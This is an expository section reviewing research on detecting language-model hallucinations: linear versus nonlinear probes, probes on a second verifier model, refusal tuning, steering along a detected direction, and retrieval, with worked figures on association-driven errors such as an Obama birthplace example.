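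## Trials of stronger probes and outside checks

A linear probe could miss association errors because a weighted sum is too simple to pick them out, or because the hidden state holds little evidence against the answer. A more flexible probe should do better if simplicity is the problem, but missing evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as another model or a reference work. Researchers have tried flexible probes and second models, and have also tested whether language models can learn to refuse instead of answering falsely, or can be steered away from false answers.

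### Nonlinear probes

A linear probe cannot use information that lies only in how two entries of a hidden state combine. Suppose entry a is +1 if the model is about to answer "Chicago" and −1 if it is about to answer "Honolulu". Entry b is +1 if the question is where Obama taught law and −1 if it is where he was born. The answer is correct when the signs match. If the four combinations are equally common, any weighted sum of a and b ranks false answers above correct ones exactly as often as below them, so every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. The product a·b is +1 for every correct answer and −1 for every false one, and a small neural network can compute it.

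The most common nonlinear probe is a multilayer perceptron, a neural network that computes many weighted sums of the hidden state, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and combines the results. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared it with a linear probe on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, whose weights were compressed to 4 bits each. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the two probes' AUROCs differed by at most 0.01. Each test set had only about 80 answers, so differences this small are well within chance.

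Lee and colleagues found an even smaller difference on larger datasets. They also built twelve alternatives to the linear probe, including some that tracked changes between layers or reduced the hidden state to a few directions, but none beat it. A heavier penalty on large weights made more difference than the form of the probe. On instruction-tuned models, it raised the linear probe's AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957, while the best multilayer probe reached 0.950. A study that compared a well-tuned network with a poorly tuned linear probe could therefore report an advantage that came from tuning rather than nonlinearity.

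Both studies used answers supplied by the datasets, whose errors may differ from those a model makes itself. In a small pilot, Lee and colleagues applied the direction that separated true from false supplied answers to TruthfulQA questions to 817 answers the model had written itself. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly below chance. They also cite a 2025 study by Liang and Wang in which multilayer probes did outperform linear ones at flagging individual tokens in freely written text.

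Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in *Detection Without Correction*, using seven models' own answers to 500 TriviaQA questions. The models ranged from 117 million to 7 billion parameters. The multilayer probe again added very little.

| Study | Source of the answers | AUROC of the linear probe | Change with a multilayer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiersilan | Datasets | 0.904 to 1.000 | −0.002 to +0.010 |
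| Lee and colleagues | Datasets | 0.937 to 0.963 | At most 0.002 either way |
| Roy and colleagues | The models | 0.583 to 0.726 | +0.5% to +1.2% |

Reading several layers at once helped about as little. Joining the layers' hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.3% to 0.8% in Roy and colleagues' tests. Averaging the scores of probes on five layers raised Lee and colleagues' result from 0.952 to 0.954.

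In Roy and colleagues' data, token probability outperformed the linear probe by 0.02 to 0.10 in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. Their abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, but the figures in their results table give 0.101. The probes learned from only 500 labeled answers, which may explain why they scored much lower than Orgad and colleagues' probes on the same dataset.

None of these studies separated out errors driven by strong associations, so a nonlinear probe might still help with errors like the one about Obama. The closest evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, whose nonlinear probes did much worse on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones. However, they had no linear probes for comparison.

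Greater flexibility alone is also unlikely to help much. The rule "correct if the signs match" holds for Obama and those two cities. To apply a similar rule to someone else, a probe must extract from the hidden state which city goes with which question, which is the fact the model failed to use. A flexible probe might find that fact if it is somewhere in the hidden state, but no probe on that model can find it if the model never learned it, as with Ivanov the chemist.

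### A probe on a second model

Tan and colleagues tried to supply the missing evidence from another model. The answering model M writes an answer as usual. A second model V, the verifier, then reads the question and that answer in a single pass, without writing anything. A separate probe on each model's hidden state estimates how likely the answer is to be false, and the detector combines the two estimates:

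score = (1 − λ)·s_M + λ·s_V

Here s_M is the score from the probe on the answering model, s_V is the score from the probe on the verifier, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. For example, if a false answer gets 0.2 from the first probe and 0.9 from the second, λ = 0.5 gives it a combined score of 0.55. Tan and colleagues tried λ in steps of 0.05 and kept the value that worked best on validation data.

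The method relies on different models making different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Qwen2.5-14B was the verifier for the other three answering models, and Llama3.1-70B was the verifier for Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four answering models and two datasets, calculated from the paper's results.

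| Errors and test data | Probe on one model | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent, in-domain | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Self-consistent, out-of-domain | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Inconsistent, in-domain | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Inconsistent, out-of-domain | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The verifier helped most where the single probe was weakest. With the verifier, in-domain scores on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.81 to 0.93, and the out-of-domain average exceeded what the single probe had achieved in-domain. By the normal-curve conversion, a detector that flags 5% of correct answers would catch about 46% of self-consistent errors, up from 34% but still less than half.

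### How much a larger verifier contributes

The gain could come from having a second view of the answer or from using a model that knows more. Tan and colleagues tested four verifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors in SciQ. The probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself scored 0.825 on these errors.

| Verifier | λ | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
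| Llama3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

With the two large verifiers, nearly all of the gain comes from the verifier. Llama3.1-70B's probe alone scored 0.874, and adding the original probe raised this by only 0.005. For Qwen2.5-72B, the best λ was 1, which discards the original probe.

One would expect this if the larger models have learned more of the answers. A verifier is given an answer it did not write, as the models were in the earliest probing studies. If the verifier has learned the correct answer, a false one conflicts with what it has stored. Lee and colleagues also used supplied answers, and their probes' AUROCs rose with model size, from between 0.86 and 0.91 for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters to nearly 0.98 for a model with 70 billion.

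Adding a small verifier improved detection slightly, even though a small verifier doesn't have greater knowledge than the original model. Each verifier's probe scored slightly below the original probe, but combining the two scored higher than either alone, by 0.01 with the Qwen model and 0.02 with the Llama model. If the original probe and the one on Llama3.2-3B made independent mistakes, and their scores followed normal distributions, the combination should reach about 0.90. It reached only 0.845, so the two probes must share many of their mistakes.

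Whether the verifier comes from a different model family seems to matter, as does its size. In the main experiment on the same errors, the combined score with Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier was 0.840, slightly lower than with the much smaller Llama3.2-3B. But these are single comparisons on one dataset, and differences of less than 0.01 may be due to chance.

A developer who can run a 70-billion-parameter verifier could also have it answer the question and compare its answer with the original model's. Tan and colleagues argue that their method needs far less computation than sampling 10 to 20 extra answers from the two models, but they do not compare it with using a single answer from the verifier. It is therefore unclear how much the probe on the verifier's hidden states adds to that simpler check.

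### Associations that both models share

A verifier should help least when it has learned the same misleading association as the first model. If it would also have answered "Chicago", the answer it reads matches the one it would have retrieved, and its probe has the same difficulty as the first model's probe. The Ivanov case is worse because, if neither model has seen any text about this chemist, both have only the surname to go on, and making the verifier larger does not help.

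Tan and colleagues did not report separate scores for shared errors, and an average can easily hide them. Suppose the combined detector scored 0.90 on errors that only one model makes and 0.50 on the 9.6% that both make. The average would be

0.904 × 0.90 + 0.096 × 0.50 = 0.86

This equals the average that Tan and colleagues achieved in-domain, so their results are compatible with a detector that fails completely whenever the two models agree on a false answer.

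The 9.6% figure probably understates how often models share an association. It includes only cases in which the second model gives the same false answer in every sample, not just in most. It also comes from comparing a model with one five times its size, which knows many of the answers. Simhi and colleagues found Jaccard similarities of 0.09 to 0.16 between models of similar size, which suggests more overlap. If two models make equally many errors on questions whose answers both know, these similarities mean that 17% to 28% of one model's errors are on questions the other also gets wrong, though not necessarily with the same answer.

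Models from different developers are most likely to share the associations they learn from widely copied text, because developers train on much of the same web data. Errors that come from one developer's later training are less likely to appear in another developer's model. Checking answers with a second model may therefore work better against repeated errors in general than against those caused by associations from widely copied text.

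### Teaching a model to refuse

Refusal tuning, which trains a language model to refuse when its answer would be false, also tests whether linear probes miss errors because they are too simple. It adjusts weights throughout the model, so the model can use information from any layer, in linear or nonlinear form. If the model still cannot learn when to refuse, the simplicity of linear probes is not the only obstacle to detecting false answers.

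Cheang and colleagues trained a Llama model to decline 1,000 questions that it had answered with unassociated errors and to repeat its original answers to 1,000 that it had answered correctly. The training data used ten ways of declining. In a test on new questions, with 200 of each kind, the model declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly.

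The model thus refused associated errors no more often than correct answers, so its refusals did nothing to separate the two. The overall effect can still look good. If the refusal rates were the same for the most popular subjects, the tuned model would handle 1,000 questions about them as follows:

| Original answer | Before tuning | Refused | Still answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 520 | 153 | 367 |
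| Associated error | 140 | 39 | 101 |
| Unassociated error | 340 | 279 | 61 |

Of the answers given, 69% would be correct, up from 52%. But associated errors would make up 62% of the remaining false answers, compared with 29% before tuning, and the user would lose 153 correct answers.

After training on associated errors, the model refused only 33% of questions that had led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues' explanation is that unassociated errors cluster together in the hidden states, so the model can learn a common pattern, while associated errors are spread among the correct answers.

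A refusal rate of 33% is hard to interpret without the rate for correct answers, which the paper shows only in a chart. For comparison, the last-token probe has an AUROC of 0.69. Assuming its scores are normally distributed, it would flag about 13% of correct answers when set to catch 33% of associated errors. If the tuned model refused more correct answers than that, it used the available signal less well than the probe did.

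### Refusals when the surname gives the answer

Wang and colleagues tested refusal tuning in their surname experiments, where they could vary the strength of the association. They added questions about unseen people to the question-and-answer training, with "I don't know" as the answer. These people's names had the same distribution as those of known people, so the model could not learn to refuse based on surname alone. They then measured accuracy on 5,000 known people and the refusal rate on 5,000 unseen people, averaged over the six attributes.

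Both measures fell as ρ rose in models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, and the decline occurred in larger models too. The paper presents these results as curves, as it does for its detectors.

Both measures fell, which suggests that the models had become worse at telling known people from unseen ones. If the association had only made the models more willing to answer, they would have refused fewer questions about unseen people but answered at least as many about known people correctly.

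Some of the lost accuracy may come from models refusing to answer questions about known people. When the surname rule is right for 90% of these people, a model that followed it would usually be correct on the attributes it covers, so wrong guesses alone are unlikely to cause a large decline. For the models trained without a surname association, almost all responses about known people were either correct or "I don't know", according to the appendix, so any accuracy those models lost came from refusing too often.

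Wang and colleagues also introduced a correlation between refusals and the wording of the question. Questions about unseen people tended to use one fixed template, while questions about known people used all the templates equally. As this correlation grew, accuracy on known people and refusals for unseen people both declined. The model probably learned to refuse questions that used this template, which would make it refuse some questions about known people and answer questions about unseen people that used other templates.

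A model can fail to learn a general habit of refusing even when its hidden states contain a usable signal. In another experiment in the appendix, Wang and colleagues trained models without a surname association to refuse questions about between one and six attributes of unseen people, then tested each attribute separately. Learning to refuse questions about one attribute did not carry over to the others. For example, a model could learn to decline questions about an unseen person's birthplace and still invent a university. Yet several detectors could tell known from unseen people in models without the association. The weak refusals on associated errors are therefore consistent with information missing from the hidden states, but they don't prove that it is missing.

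### Steering along the detected direction

If a probe finds a direction that separates correct from false answers, changing the hidden state along it might correct an error. Roy and colleagues tested this with the difference between the average hidden states for false and correct answers, v, at the layer where the probe worked best. They changed the hidden state h just before the model wrote its answer:

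h′ = h + αv

The constant α took six values, from −3 to +3 standard deviations. None of the 42 combinations of model and value of α turned a false answer into a correct one. Judging by the models' accuracies, the trials covered about 2,400 false answers.

The result is surprisingly clean because Roy and colleagues also repeated the test with random sampling, where a model that answers again should get a few earlier errors right by luck, even without steering. Steering may have damaged the text, or exact-match scoring may have rejected some essentially correct answers. The paper describes no unsteered rerun that would show how many corrections to expect by chance.

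The design also limits the conclusion to changes at one layer and one position at a time. Simhi and colleagues changed 48 attention heads and corrected some errors. They corrected a larger share of the errors on questions the model knew the answer to. Roy and colleagues pooled all errors, and their smallest models got about 90% of the questions wrong, so most of those models' errors probably came from missing knowledge.

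Other results show that such directions can influence a model's output. Lee and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. The model became less truthful when they strengthened the direction associated with hallucination and more truthful when they removed it. Baseten, which provides computing services for AI models, reports that steering in one direction raised a model's hallucination rate to 0.86 and steering in the other gave a rate of 0.35. But choosing among supplied answers is easier than producing a correct one, and a model can lower its hallucination rate by making fewer or vaguer claims.

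The vector v is the same for every question, so it cannot contain the name of a particular city. At best, steering can help a model use a fact it has stored. It might shift the answer about Obama from Chicago to Honolulu, but it cannot produce Toronto as the answer about Ivanov, because the model has not stored that fact.

### Retrieval and fact-checking

A reference work can supply the missing fact. Cheang and colleagues recommend adding retrieval or fact-checking to detectors that read hidden states. Retrieval means finding relevant documents and giving them to the model or a checker. Roy and colleagues suggest deciding when to retrieve by using a probe before the model answers.

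Neither study measures how many confident or association-driven errors retrieval would correct, and neither do Tan and colleagues or Wang and colleagues. The recommendation therefore rests on reasoning rather than a trial.

A model can answer incorrectly even when it has the right document. In Richard Wang's financial study, models repeated false answers even with the relevant excerpts from company filings. Many of those errors were in the calculation, though, and copying a person's birthplace from a document is much easier.

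Aiersilan's study also measured how widely the last token of the answer spreads its attention, which requires no trained probe. On HaluEval, where the prompt contains a passage with the relevant knowledge, this measure scored 0.87 to 0.94 in the first layer. On the three datasets without such a passage, it scored only 0.49 to 0.77, even in the best of three layers.

The first layer does little processing, so this measure may mostly detect whether the answer's words appear in the passage. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text control also showed that correct and false answers in HaluEval are easy to separate by their wording. Word matching would be a poor way to catch an association error, since an article about Obama mentions both Honolulu and Chicago. A useful checker has to identify which city the article gives as his birthplace.

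A system that uses a probe to decide when to retrieve documents would also fail to correct the errors that the probe misses. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers about popular subjects, the detector missed 116 of 140 associated errors. If the system checked only flagged answers, those 116 errors would reach the user even if every check gave the right answer. To correct them, the system would have to retrieve documents for unflagged answers too.
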